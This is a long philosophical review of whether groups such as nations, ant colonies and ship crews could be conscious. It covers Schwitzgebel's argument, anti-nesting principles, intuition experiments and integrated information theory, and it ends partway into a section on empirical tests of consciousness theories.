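Few materialists will want to deny that rabbits are conscious. Rabbits have brains much like ours and seem to feel pain and fear. A philosopher who thinks consciousness requires language would deny that rabbits are conscious, but would have to deny it of dogs and human infants too. A language requirement might not exclude the United States, since the State Department announces the country's position on foreign affairs and other countries respond to what it says.

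An eliminativist holds that nobody is conscious, because the concept is too confused to apply to anything. Schwitzgebel replies that he can restate the argument in terms of whatever people and rabbits do have. This seems fair, since even an eliminativist needs some way to tell a person with a toothache from a toy robot.

The claim about aliens is more open to dispute. Schwitzgebel thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny experience to creatures who write eloquently about their dreams and emotions just because they have no neurons. He adds that if the universe is as large as most cosmologists think, some such creatures probably exist, and it would be strange if only we had experiences. Materialists who identify human pain with a particular brain process can mostly agree. They might say that aliens feel pain through a different process, or that they feel something other than pain.

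Ned Block's 1978 thought experiment is a famous objection to the idea that groups can be conscious. In it, the people of China form a communication network that copies the functional organisation of a human brain. Block thinks it absurd that this network would be conscious. If he is right, functional organisation is not enough for consciousness, and something about our biology matters as well. John Searle held a similar view about arrangements of beer cans, wire and windmills. He thought a conscious system must duplicate the brain's causal powers and allowed that quite different mechanisms might do so, but he did not explain how to tell which ones would.

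Schwitzgebel replies that Block and Searle cannot rely on common sense only when it suits them. It may be common sense that the nation and the beer cans are not conscious, but it is also common sense that articulate aliens with unfamiliar insides would be. If consciousness does not require neurons, Block and Searle need to name the feature of neurons that matters and that other systems could share. This shows that their position is incomplete, but not that it is false. Someone could reasonably think that alien biochemistry might support experience and that people passing messages to one another could not, without yet being able to say why.

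Block's nation also differs from any real country, because its citizens deliberately reproduce the organisation of a brain. The philosopher D.H.M. Brooks imagined a similar "Brain City" and was willing to call it conscious. Schwitzgebel lists Brooks, William Lycan and Bryce Huebner as philosophers who accept that a group could be conscious in hypothetical conditions but do not claim that any actual group is. One can therefore consistently accept that Block's nation is conscious and deny that the United States is. The United States does have a stronger case for consciousness than Block's nation in one respect, because it has been dealing with its surroundings for a long time, and some philosophers think that a system's internal states can represent the world only if the system has the right kind of history in it.

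### Scattered bodies and conscious parts

Schwitzgebel argues that a country's parts do not have to touch one another for it to be conscious, although we are not used to thinking of scattered things as subjects. He imagines the Sirian supersquids, sea creatures as intelligent as people, with most of their brain distributed among a thousand tentacles. Their nerves carry light instead of electrochemical signals. A supersquid can detach its tentacles and send them off to hunt, and they keep exchanging signals so fast that its thinking is hardly disrupted. Supersquids report a unified stream of experience.

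The example makes it hard to see why empty space between the parts should rule out consciousness. But Schwitzgebel stipulates that the detached tentacles remain as well connected as before, and people are connected to one another much more loosely. A critic can therefore accept that the supersquids are conscious and still hold that the United States is too poorly integrated to be conscious.

Another invention, the Antarean antheads, is closer to a group. They look like woolly mammoths, but have ten million tiny insects in their heads and humps instead of neurons. Their behaviour arises from the interaction of these insects, each of which has its own senses and nervous system. Antheads think about ten times more slowly than we do, but they hold political office and appreciate Shakespeare, though no individual insect knows anything about him. If the antheads are conscious and their insects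 are too, then one conscious being can be made of others.

In 1965, Hilary Putnam was defending functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system and not by what the system is made of. Without limits, functionalism might count a beehive as a subject of pain. To exclude "swarms of bees as single pain-feelers", Putnam stipulated that no organism capable of feeling pain can be divided into parts that are each capable of feeling pain. He gave no further argument for the rule. Philosophers call rules of this kind *anti-nesting principles*.

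Block objected with a second thought experiment. Suppose that very small conscious creatures enter your brain, and each decides to do the work of one neuron or part of one. You behave as before and still say that you are conscious. If we extend Putnam's rule from pain to consciousness in general, you have stopped being conscious, and a single such creature would have been enough to cause this.

This is a strong objection to a complete ban. It is also hard to reconcile with Block's nation, because conscious beings do the work of neurons in both cases, yet most of us want to say that you remain conscious and the nation never was. Someone who shares Block's view of biology might reply that most of your brain is still living tissue, but that reply gets weaker as the creatures replace more neurons. If they replaced all of them, the main remaining differences between you and the nation would be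 size, the means of communication, and the fact that you were conscious to begin with. It isn't clear that any of these should determine whether something is conscious.

Integrated information theory has its own anti-nesting principle, which holds that only the level that integrates the most information is conscious. The Daily Ant's *Philosophy Phriday Anty Nesting and Anty Combination* (2019) explains that, under this principle, ants and their colony cannot both be conscious.

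### What a country has in common with a brain

Materialists tend to say that brains are special because they process information in complex ways, pursue goals flexibly, and monitor themselves and their surroundings. Schwitzgebel argues that the United States does all of these things. It responds to attacks, watches space for asteroids, counts its own population through the Census Bureau, and sends its army around mountains rather than into them. He asks whether this behavior is less coordinated than a hamster's.

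He also compares amounts of information. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. The United States has only about 3 × 10⁸ people, but a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells, and people spend most of their time looking at things that other people made or arranged. If 1/300 of this visual stimulation counts as communication between people, the total is similar to the brain's:

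3 × 10⁸ people × 10⁸ cells × 1/300 = 10¹⁴

The method gives a high estimate, because the cells in an eye send their signals to the brain through only about a million nerve fibres. Counting fibres instead would reduce the total to 10¹². That may still be enough for consciousness, since a mouse has fewer than 10⁸ neurons and, if each had 10³ connections, would have fewer than 10¹¹ in total. So if the United States lacks something that consciousness requires, it probably isn't the number of connections.

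One might object that a country isn't a living organism. Schwitzgebel answers that an android or a brain in a vat might be conscious without being one. He also thinks countries are more like organisms than we suppose, since they distribute food, defend themselves and occasionally reproduce by splitting. The more serious objections concern how information moves and who does the thinking.

Andy Clark argued in 2009 that consciousness depends on fast, high-capacity synchrony between neurons. He was explaining why human consciousness stays inside the head, but if every conscious being needs such synchrony, the United States is not conscious. Schwitzgebel responds by imagining planet-sized aliens whose thoughts take hours to pass from one part of the alien to another. If they were otherwise like us, he thinks we would have no good reason to deny that they have experiences. A materialist with independent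 evidence that speed matters could still deny this, but would then be rejecting the most general form of the claim about aliens.

Fred Dretske objected in correspondence that the United States' representations depend on the conscious states of other beings. A column of mercury represents the temperature because we use it as a thermometer, and nobody thinks this makes it conscious. Schwitzgebel replies that people use a thermometer from outside, whereas citizens are parts of the United States. An anthead's opinions about Shakespeare also depend on what its insects do. This is a good answer if we already accept that antheads are conscious, but it does nothing to persuade someone who thinks that representations still get their meaning from other minds when those minds are parts of the system.

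David Chalmers suggested a different objection, without endorsing it. The abilities of the United States may come mostly from those of its individual people, and only slightly from how the people are connected. The extreme case is a mammoth steered by two little people who sit in its hump and talk to each other. We would attribute the mammoth's intelligence to the two people and see no need for a third conscious subject.

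Schwitzgebel agrees that this is plausible for the mammoth, but notes that subsystems also do much of a brain's work. A rabbit may detect a snake mainly through its visual system, which then passes the result to the rest of the brain. He also thinks 300 million people exchanging huge amounts of information are too unlike two people in conversation for the comparison to settle much.

This reply weakens Chalmers's suggestion less than Schwitzgebel thinks. A rabbit's visual system can detect a snake, but it cannot choose a home or look after young, as the whole rabbit can. A single American can do nearly everything that Schwitzgebel credits to the country, including making plans, keeping records and issuing threats, though on a smaller scale. The country's abilities therefore depend on the intelligence of its parts in a way that the rabbit's do not.

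The objection is even stronger for small teams. Schwitzgebel wonders in passing whether an aircraft carrier might be conscious, and mentions Hutchins's study of navigation, but gives no answer. The team on the *Palau* fixes the ship's position every three minutes from three bearings, each a whole number of degrees out of 360. That is about 25 bits per fix, or 0.14 bits per second. The sailors also exchange other words and glances, but the team is much more like the two people in the mammoth than like ten million insects. Even someone who accepts Schwitzgebel's conclusion about the United States has little reason to extend it to ten people navigating a ship.

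Daniel Dennett had a more practical objection. He thought it misleading to call the United States conscious because people would imagine that it was conscious as they are. Schwitzgebel accepts the need for caution. A country that gets "angry" can impose an embargo, but it doesn't have an angry person's bodily reactions, such as blood rushing to the head. *What it might be like to be a group agent* similarly argues that a group could in principle be conscious, but that its consciousness would probably differ substantially from that of its members. If so, a conscious crew might feel nothing like a sailor's fear when the steering fails.

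### Kammerer's narrower ban

François Kammerer tried to keep what is attractive in Putnam's rule without its consequences for people with tiny creatures in their brains. Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, grants that the right functional organisation is normally enough for a conscious state. He then adds an exception. The whole does not have that conscious state if some part of it plays a role that meets both of these conditions:

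- The part can play the role only if it has conscious mental states that represent the whole, such as beliefs about what the whole is doing or should do.
- If no part played a role of that kind, the whole would no longer have the organisation needed for the conscious state.

In other words, a group that seems conscious only because its members are consciously thinking about the group is not conscious. The principle gives more plausible results than a complete ban in several cases:

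| Case | Complete ban on conscious parts | Kammerer's principle |
|---|---|---|
| Antheads with conscious insects | Not conscious | Conscious, since the insects know nothing of the whole |
| A person in whom tiny conscious creatures replace neurons | Not conscious | Conscious, since an ordinary neuron could do the same work |
| A group with the right organisation whose members do not know it exists | Not conscious | Can be conscious |
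| The United States | Not conscious | Not conscious, since its organisation depends on citizens who think about it |

The principle applies to one mental state at a time. Suppose the creatures in your brain are brilliant mathematicians and make you talk about a theorem no human could understand. If you can do this only while they keep intervening, Kammerer says you remain conscious but have no conscious thoughts about the theorem. If they alter your brain once and then leave you to talk about it unaided, your thoughts about it are conscious. They are then like a surgeon, who changes how your brain works without becoming part of it.

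This feature may weaken Kammerer's conclusion about the United States. A country whose people had never heard of it could not conduct foreign policy or fight a war. But its farmers, lorry drivers and shopkeepers would still feed one another and respond to shortages, since they can do both without thinking about the country. If this much organisation were enough for some simple experience, Kammerer's principle would not rule that experience out. He says that such a population would lack the complexity that made the United States a candidate for consciousness. This is plausible if a candidate must be as complex as a person, but less obvious if it need only be as complex as a rabbit.

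Schwitzgebel (2016) said in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that he had not seen a better defence of an anti-nesting principle, but he raised three concerns about it.

Kammerer's principle still allows other actual groups to be conscious, which Kammerer himself presents as an advantage of his view. Schwitzgebel cares more about whether any actual group is conscious than about the United States in particular. He also suggests that the principle might not exclude even the United States, because people who think about "the United States" may have in mind its government or territory, and not the loose collection of people and artefacts that he is discussing. That looks like a technicality, because their thoughts probably overlap enough with what he means.

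Schwitzgebel illustrates his concern about motivation with an imaginary worker, Leo, who manages the video feeds through which a conscious group sees part of an ocean trench. On Monday Leo doesn't know the group exists. On Tuesday he finds out but works as usual. On Wednesday he is depressed and keeps working only because he thinks the group would otherwise lose its view of the trench. On Thursday he feels better and no longer needs this reason. If his thought about the group is "required" on Wednesday, the group loses its visual experience that day and gets it back on Thursday, although neither the feeds nor the group's behaviour has changed.

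Kammerer could reply that Leo's job never requires the thought, since he did it on Monday without it. But functionalists generally hold that any task can be broken down into steps too simple to need consciousness. If "requires" is read strictly enough, then, no job requires conscious thoughts about the group, and the principle excludes nothing. On a middle reading, a job requires such thoughts if nobody could in practice do it without them. A video technician's job doesn't require them, while an ambassador's probably does. This reading stops the experience from coming and going from day to day in Leo's case, but the answer will be unclear for many jobs, and it is odd for the existence of an experience to depend on them.

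The remaining dispute is whether Kammerer has any reason for the principle apart from wanting to avoid the conclusion. He appeals to simplicity. We don't think a puppet is conscious, because the puppeteer's mind already explains what it does, and he argues that we likewise shouldn't add a mind to a group whose members' minds explain its behaviour. Schwitzgebel answers that cells and molecules could arguably explain human behaviour too, yet we don't conclude that people lack experiences. He thinks that limiting the rule to cases where the parts have minds needs further justification. He also notes that the group-level explanation is often simpler. For example, saying that an army landed at a certain beach because it offered the clearest path to the capital is far shorter than describing every general's and private's motives.

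A commenter on Schwitzgebel's blog post *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle* (2015) proposed deriving an anti-nesting principle from the more general principle that there are no mental differences without physical differences. If the derivation worked, it would answer the objection that anti-nesting principles are ad hoc.

Schwitzgebel is right that simplicity doesn't show that groups lack experiences, but it does mean that anyone who says groups have them must give a reason. We believe that people are conscious partly because each of us knows it in our own case, so we would still believe it if cells completely explained human behaviour. Nobody knows in this way that the United States is conscious. If its members' thoughts and relations explain everything it does, its behaviour is no separate evidence that it has experiences of its own, and the case for its consciousness depends on a theory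 about which kinds of organisation are conscious.

### How much intuition can settle

Many people reject the conclusion because it sounds crazy. Psychologists and philosophers have therefore tested how it sounds to people who have no theory to defend. The best-known experiments are by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz (2008). In one study, participants rated ten sentences about a company called Acme Corporation from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Some described the company as having states such as intentions, and others as having states that philosophers usually count as experiences.

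Participants were willing to say that Acme intended things but generally unwilling to say that it felt things. Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people distinguish phenomenal consciousness from other mental states and don't attribute it to groups. Knobe later described research in which people's answers about God and Google followed the same pattern.

One sentence did not fit so well, because participants gave surprisingly high ratings to the statement that Acme was experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising. In a quick follow-up, a version with "experiencing" averaged 2.9 and one with "feeling" averaged 3.9. Knobe and Prinz thought that the original ratings might have been high by chance. The follow-up also shows how much a single word can matter, and here "feeling" made the sentence sound more natural rather than less.

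Sytsma and Machery argued that the experiments did not support Knobe and Prinz's conclusion. Corporations and people differ in what they do and how they work, as well as in whether they feel anything. "Acme is in pain" may sound odd because Acme has no body to injure and does not wince. Another study by Knobe and Prinz compared sentences with and without the word "feeling", such as "is feeling upset" and "is upset", but the sentences were not well matched in other respects. Later experiments with better-matched sentences did not find the same difference. Sytsma and Machery, for example, found no significant difference between "Microsoft is depressed" and "Microsoft is feeling depressed".

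Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian (2010), in *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, compared how participants in the United States and Hong Kong attributed experiences and other mental states to individuals and groups. Participants in Hong Kong distinguished less between individuals and groups than Americans did. The reluctance to attribute mental states to groups therefore varies between cultures, and a philosopher who finds group experience absurd cannot assume that everyone else does.

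These experiments measure which sentences people find natural, and a true sentence can sound strange. The results are too mixed to support the claim that common sense plainly rejects group consciousness, but they don't show whether groups are conscious. Even if everyone agreed that Acme felt nothing, their agreement would be evidence about Acme only if people could detect experiences in corporations, and nobody has shown that they can.

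Doubts about our intuitions affect Schwitzgebel's argument as well as his critics'. He tells us to distrust the feeling that a conscious country is absurd, but he relies on our readiness to accept that supersquids and antheads are conscious. 80,000 Hours' interview with him opens with the observation that nothing pushes our intuitions towards accuracy on questions such as which space aliens would be conscious. He can still say that it would be arbitrary to accept one strange creature and reject another with the same relevant organisation. A materialist can meet this demand for consistency by accepting that the United States is conscious or by becoming less sure about the aliens.

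## What theories of consciousness say about groups

Schwitzgebel's argument relies on whatever features materialists think make people and rabbits conscious. Materialists disagree about what those features are, and their answers have different implications for groups. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015) compares the main answers. List accepts that a group agent can be aware of things in the functional sense. For example, the FBI can be aware of a fact in an investigation, and List's own university has something like sleep when it shuts its offices during the vacation and would reopen only for an emergency. But he thinks we cannot infer experience from these functions without a bridge principle connecting the two.

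The form of a principle determines what it can show about a group. If the principle is that every system with feature F is conscious, it can show that a group is conscious, but a group without F might be conscious for some other reason. Ruling out consciousness in a group requires a principle that only systems with F are conscious, which can never show that a group is conscious. A principle can also make experience a matter of degree. Philosophers disagree about whether the true principle could have been different. Some materialists think it could not, while David Chalmers thinks it is a law of nature, like the law of gravity. This disagreement makes little difference to groups, because both sides still need to find out which principle is true.

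### Seven candidates

List wants a principle to give the right answer in clear cases before we rely on it for groups. It should imply that people, chimpanzees and dogs are conscious and that tables and combustion engines are not, and it shouldn't look as if somebody made it up to fit those cases. Each of his candidates either has trouble with this or leaves something important unexplained:

| What goes with experience | Result for groups | Main weakness |
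|---|---|---|
| Any agency or cognition | Group agents are conscious | Simple robots are too, and perhaps thermostats |
| Agency or cognition above some level of complexity | Some group agents may be conscious | Nobody has a principled way to set the level |
| Higher-order thought, meaning thoughts about one's own mental states | Suitably organised groups are conscious | It probably excludes most animals |
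| A living brain, perhaps with synchronised activity | Groups are not conscious | It doesn't explain what is special about brains |
| Any information processing | Group agents are conscious | Thermostats are too, and the unity of experience remains unexplained |
| A global workspace | A group with a workspace is conscious | It may explain only access consciousness |
| Integrated information | Groups have very little consciousness or none | Integration may not be enough for experience |

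People who infer experience from a group's impressive abilities are in effect relying on one of the first two principles. The complexity principle avoids counting thermostats as conscious, but someone has to choose the threshold. Requiring language would exclude dogs, while requiring only what a mouse can do would include many companies, because a company can draw on the language and reasoning of its staff.

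According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when its subject also represents being in that state. A court that notices a conflict between two of its own rulings arguably has a representation of this kind, and List sees no barrier to groups having one. The usual objection to these theories is that they may exclude animals, since researchers dispute whether even chimpanzees can think about their own experiences. A defender can reply that the required representation is simpler than a thought. But a simpler representation is also easier for a company to have, so a version of the theory that implies dogs are conscious will probably imply that some organisations are too.

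A principle that ties consciousness to living brains excludes groups, but it does not distinguish a waking brain from one in a coma. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that the difference might lie in neurons firing together about 40 times a second. They later stopped treating this synchronised firing as sufficient for consciousness. People also lose consciousness during generalised seizures, even though their neurons fire intensely and in synchrony.

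### Putting an ant colony on the scales

Friedman and Søvik (2019), in *The ant colony as a test for scientific theories of consciousness*, use ant colonies to find out what such theories commit us to. Researchers would like a theory they could apply to any system to determine whether it is conscious, but nobody trusts any current theory to do this yet. Friedman and Søvik therefore apply each theory to the same system, an ant colony, and ask whether the result makes sense. They take no position on whether colonies are conscious.

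Theories that tie consciousness to brain anatomy imply that an ant colony isn't conscious, since a colony isn't a brain. Theories that tie consciousness to patterns of activity are harder to apply. Colonies have collective rhythms that arise from interactions between ants, over periods ranging from seconds to a year. Anyone who treats the brain's rhythms as a sign of consciousness has to explain why the colony's slower rhythms aren't a sign of it too.

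Friedman and Søvik also discuss Andrew Barron and Colin Klein's 2016 theory that an animal has subjective experience if its nervous system combines information into a single model of the world centred on the animal itself. Barron and Klein think that insects qualify and that jellyfish do not, because a jellyfish's nervous system has no centre. An ant colony has no centre either, yet it uses the space around its nest efficiently, and spatial illusions can fool it. Friedman and Søvik ask why a centre should matter, given that it doesn't seem to change behaviour. Barron and Klein could answer that behaviour is only a clue and that their theory concerns internal organisation, but they would still need to say what counts as a centre.

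Other researchers look for signs of emotion. They train an animal to expect something good after one signal and something bad after another, upset it, and give it a signal halfway between the two. If it hesitates more than usual, they infer that it is in a bad mood. Such experiments have produced positive results in honeybees and crayfish. Nobody had tried one on a whole colony, but Friedman and Søvik imagine shaking a nest and checking whether the colony then forages less after an ambiguous signal. A critic would say that only the individual ants were upset. Friedman and Søvik reply that a drug also acts directly on only a small fraction of a person's cells, and we still say the person has changed.

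Nobody knows whether ant colonies are conscious, so what a theory implies about them cannot prove it wrong. Applying a theory to colonies can still show that it is vague, or that its supporters exempt colonies without giving a reason.

### A workspace on the bridge

In global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, many specialised processes run in the brain at the same time. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared "workspace", which makes it available to all of them. Baars identified consciousness with this arrangement, which does not require neurons. The chart on the *Palau* arguably gives the bridge a workspace, though a slow one with very few kinds of content.

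An essay on the website Reducing Suffering shows how easily an organisation can fit a description of this sort. Ward's 2011 theory holds that the brain's cortex computes the contents of consciousness and that the thalamus, a structure deeper in the brain, displays and so experiences the results. The essay rewrites Ward's sentences to describe a company, with junior employees as the cortex, managers as the thalamus and the working day as waking. The author then asks which of the managers' activities "gives rise to" the company's "corporateness". This is a silly question, because nothing is left to explain once we know what everyone in the company does. The author, an eliminativist, thinks the question of what gives rise to consciousness is confused in the same way.

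One could object that if a company fits a theory's description of consciousness but feels no pain, the description has left something out. Chalmers similarly objects that Baars's theory doesn't explain why we experience the information in the workspace. A group with a workspace has access consciousness, but we can conclude that it has experiences only if we also assume that experience is nothing more than this kind of access. Some functionalists assume this, and they should be willing to accept that an organisation with a workspace is conscious.

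### Measuring integration

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, ties experience to how far a system's parts depend on one another. The theory's measure of this integration is phi, and a higher phi means more consciousness. A digital camera with a million light sensors can be in 2^1,000,000 different states, but the sensors together carry no integrated information because each responds only to its own small piece of the scene.

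There are several versions of phi. Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, give this formula:

φ = Σₖ H(part k at t₀ | part k at t₁) − H(whole at t₀ | whole at t₁)

H(a | b) is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about a when we know b. The sum is the uncertainty that remains about a system's earlier state if we examine each part's current state on its own, and the last term is what remains if we examine the whole. Phi is how much less uncertainty remains when we examine the whole rather than each part separately.

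Suppose two sailors each hold a card that is either black or white, with all four combinations equally likely. In one pair each sailor keeps his card, and in another pair the two swap.

| Uncertainty that remains | Each keeps his card | They swap |
|---|---|---|
| About the first sailor's earlier card, from his present card alone | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| About the second sailor's earlier card, from his present card alone | 0 bits | 1 bit |
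| About both earlier cards, from both present cards | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Phi | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 bits | 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits |

Both pairs preserve the same two bits, so an outsider could recover the starting cards perfectly from either. Two systems can therefore have the same capability but different phi. If the theory is right, they can also differ in what they experience, and we could not detect that difference by watching them remember cards successfully.

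It is hard to believe that two people create another conscious subject, even a faint one, by swapping cards. Tononi can avoid this result because his full theory requires more than a phi above zero. But the example is a reason not to treat a positive phi alone as a sign of experience.

A pair can be divided in only one way, but for a larger system we must choose where to cut. Tononi uses the cut that leaves the two parts as independent as possible. A system therefore has a low phi if any way of dividing it loses little information. There are 511 ways to cut a team of ten in two, and about 6 × 10²⁹ ways to cut a network of a hundred machines, so exact calculation soon becomes impossible.

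The theory does have some evidence in its favour. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex but seems to contribute little or nothing to consciousness, which the theory explains by the cortex's greater integration. Also, when researchers send a magnetic pulse into a conscious person's brain, it sets off a widespread response that differs from place to place. When consciousness fades, the response stays local or becomes much the same everywhere.

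The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues against the theory by describing a mathematically possible system that has very high phi but only carries out a mechanical calculation. If he is right that it would not be conscious, integration isn't sufficient for experience. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, considers it fairly uncontroversial that integration is necessary, but bold to claim that it is sufficient.

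### Phi in work groups, Wikipedia and the internet

Engel and Malone calculated phi for three kinds of system. In their first study, 68 groups of four people did tasks such as thinking up uses for a brick, solving visual puzzles and remembering details of videos. Some groups talked face to face and others used text chat. The researchers recorded who was speaking in each fifth of a second, or who wrote each line of chat. Phi correlated at r = 0.370 with the groups' collective intelligence, which was their score on a general factor like the one Woolley and colleagues had reported. Variation in phi was therefore associated with about 14% of the variation in scores. Without one borderline outlier, the correlation was 0.290 and the share was about 8%.

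The second study covered 999 Wikipedia articles. Engel and Malone treated each article's editors as a group and counted an editor as active whenever they made an edit. Groups tended to have a higher phi in the weeks before their articles reached the higher quality grades, even after accounting for the number of editors and how much each one edited.

In the third study, the researchers used six years of traffic through one internet connection and counted a computer as active when it sent data. Phi rose over time in samples of 100 machines when they sampled in any of three ways that followed the connections between machines, but not when they picked machines at random. They expected this, because machines picked at random from hundreds of thousands have little to do with one another.

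These are interesting findings about how people and machines interact, but they don't show that groups with a higher phi have more experience. The calculation used only when each member was active. If four actors read out nonsense with the same timing as one of the groups, they would get the same phi. Integrated information theory is about how the physical parts of a system affect one another, and a record of speaking turns leaves almost all of that out.

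The measures were also approximate. For the small groups, Engel and Malone used Adam Barrett and Anil Seth's measure, which subtracts the information each part carries about its own later state from the information the whole carries about its own. This gives the same results as before for the two pairs of sailors. But if both sailors always start with the same colour and keep their cards, the whole carries only one bit, because the second card always matches the first. Each part also carries one bit, so phi is 1 − 2 = −1. Tegmark notes that such negative values make this measure hard to interpret.

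The other two studies needed a rougher approximation that treats every editor or machine as a separate part. In the internet study, 67% of the calculations at first gave impossible values or no value. The researchers fixed this by removing the machines whose activity varied least. Tegmark adds that passively watching a system may not reveal how its parts affect one another. For example, two people might start talking one after the other because a new puzzle appeared on both their screens.

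Even a perfect measure of phi would have shown only that phi correlates with good performance. Showing that it correlates with experience in groups would require groups whose experiences we could check independently of phi. Engel and Malone present phi only as a measure of a certain kind of complexity in how people interact, and they allow that a simpler measure might predict performance just as well.

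### Do organisations have much integrated information?

List gives three reasons to expect phi to be low in real organisations, and Max Kramer replies to each in *What it might be like to be a group agent*.

In a large organisation, the members of a department depend more on one another than on other departments. One cut between nearly independent departments is enough to keep the phi of the whole company low. Kramer agrees that public relations depends little on what human resources does from day to day. But a sports team can move the ball up the field only if its players depend on one another, and soldiers in a platoon constantly update one another on the enemy and their own supplies. Kramer thinks the information relevant to the group's task is what matters. Even a company combines such information from all its departments when it acts as a whole.

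His examples show that List's point about departments doesn't apply to every group. However, measuring only task-relevant information changes the theory. Phi depends on how much the physical states of the parts affect one another, whatever those states represent. The weakest cut through a platoon would still run between soldiers, because they affect one another only through words, sights and signals, while the two halves of any one soldier's cortex affect each other far more.

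List also considers the board of directors, which might be the company's equivalent of a cortex. He argues that much of the board would still function in an orderly way if a random process replaced part of it, so its members cannot depend on one another very much. Kramer doubts this and offers doubles tennis as a counterexample, because if one player moved at random, the other would have to cover the whole court.

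A random process can disrupt a board a great deal, as Kramer suspected. Suppose nine directors decide by majority, and each is equally likely to vote either way. If one of them votes by tossing a coin, the coin decides the result only when the other eight split evenly, which happens 27% of the time. If four vote by tossing coins, the other five can guarantee the result only when they all agree, which happens about 6% of the time.

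But this doesn't give the board a high phi. If we describe the board only by nine yes-or-no votes, its phi cannot exceed nine bits, however strongly the directors depend on one another. By comparison, a mouse's brain has tens of millions of neurons. Describing the directors in more detail would mostly add activity inside their individual heads.

That is close to List's remaining reason, Chalmers's suggestion that a group's individual members do most of its work. Kramer replies that long-term partners often rely on each other to remember different things, and that ideas in a brainstorming session come from combining what different people say. These are real contributions from interaction, but List already grants that they exist. Two partners trying to recall a friend's name may exchange a dozen words, while each partner's brain recognises speech, searches memory and produces sentences. Kramer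 would need to show that the exchange is large compared with the processing inside each brain.

If integrated information theory is true, List is probably right about ordinary companies, courts and crews. He allows that a science-fiction group might have a high phi. His argument requires only that a high phi be necessary for a high level of consciousness, so Aaronson's objection doesn't affect it. The argument fails if experience does not depend on this kind of integration.

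### Can a group and its members both be conscious?

Integrated information theory's anti-nesting principle, the exclusion postulate, would rule out consciousness in any group whose members each had a higher phi than the group, even if the group's phi were fairly high. The postulate also implies that the cortex is conscious and the whole brain is not, because the cortex has the higher phi. Tononi defends it partly on grounds of simplicity. He and Koch also argue for it from the claim that every experience is definite, meaning that it has exactly the content it has and flows at one particular speed.

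The postulate implies that the *Palau*'s crew cannot be conscious while any of its members is, and the pelorus operator is conscious. If the crew's phi ever rose above that of every sailor, the sailors would stop having experiences, although they might go on taking bearings as before.

Kramer accepts that experiences are definite but denies that this supports exclusion. Several people can each have a definite experience of the same scene, and a group's experience could be equally definite but have different content. He suggests that a group could be aware of the most common age among its members even if each member knew only their own age. This example is doubtful, because it is unclear in what sense the group is aware of the answer until somebody collects the ages, but his main point does not depend on it. Roelofs (2019), in *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, likewise argues that conscious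 ants would not prevent a colony from being conscious, without claiming that either is conscious.

Kramer's reply shows that exclusion does not follow from definiteness. But an enormous number of overlapping collections of neurons in one person's brain have a phi above zero. Without the exclusion postulate or some other rule for choosing between them, each would be a separate subject.

### How several experiences could become one

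Kramer describes a group's perspective as a composite of its members' perspectives, so he also has to explain how several subjects' experiences could make up the experience of one further subject. Philosophers call this the *combination problem*. It is best known as a difficulty for panpsychists, who think the basic constituents of matter have some form of experience and must explain how these experiences add up to a person's.

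The philosopher Sam Coleman argues that subjects cannot combine in this way. Suppose one person sees nothing but red and another sees nothing but blue. A third subject who saw red and blue side by side would share neither person's experience, because each of them sees only one colour. If the two original points of view survive, there are still only two subjects, and if they merge into one, they no longer exist for the new subject to contain.

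Roelofs answers that one experience can belong to more than one subject. Seeing red may feel as if it excludes everything else while the person is isolated, but lose that quality when it becomes part of a larger whole. Kramer adds that a group would need to combine only what its task requires. If one soldier hears a loud noise and another hears silence, Kramer thinks the platoon hears the noise, because it has to respond to loud noises. This explains why hearing the noise would be useful to the platoon, but not how a soldier's hearing could become the platoon's.

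Kramer also concludes that a group's experience would come and go with its tasks, so a corporation would be in "zombie-mode" outside working hours. A platoon, on this account, might see and hear but would probably have no sense of touch. These predictions are specific, but nobody knows how to check them.

A functionalist can avoid the combination problem by denying that a group's experience is made up of its members' experiences. Schwitzgebel's imagined antheads, mammoth-like creatures with insects in place of neurons, can enjoy Shakespeare although none of their insects do, so an anthead's experience needn't be a blend of its insects' experiences. On this view, the members matter because of what they do and how they are connected. The functionalist still needs a bridge principle to specify which connections are enough for consciousness.

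### A self made of messages

Fitz (2025) proposes that the relevant connections are a particular kind of communication. Fitz thinks consciousness arises when a collection of predicting systems learns to describe itself in a shared language. The paper, *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, is named for the hypothesis that consciousness is a functional property that a computer could have as well as a brain.

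The planned experiment starts with a simple artificial world such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on the state of their neighbours. Many small neural networks each receive data from one patch of the grid and predict what will happen there. They also exchange messages with nearby networks, but these are too short to contain everything a network has computed, so each network has to select what to send and infer what the messages it receives mean. Fitz expects a common code to develop, and with it a representation of the whole collection as one lasting thing. This collective self would exist in the pattern of communication, not in any single network.

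Limited communication is essential to the proposal. Fitz argues that if every network could read the complete state of every other, they would synchronise without needing a language or forming a collective self. Fitz also proposes measuring consciousness by the disappearance of holes in the networks' shared understanding. For example, three networks might understand one another in pairs without any understanding that all three share, which we can draw as a triangle with an empty middle. Such holes disappear as the networks come to share more.

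The sailors on the *Palau* also exchange short messages in a shared code, and no one tells the others everything he sees. So if Fitz is right, human teams might be candidates for consciousness as well. The proposed experiments could show that a collective self-model develops out of communication, which would be a remarkable result. But a self-model is functional, and Fitz assumes from the start that consciousness is too. Someone who doubts that assumption could accept every result and still deny that the networks experience anything. Fitz is outlining a long-term research programme and leaves much of the work to later papers.

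### How well supported the theories are

The Cogitate Consortium's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in April 2025, reports a test of global workspace theory and integrated information theory. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each predicted, and researchers who favored neither theory ran the experiments. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while the researchers recorded their brain activity with scanners or with electrodes inside the skull.

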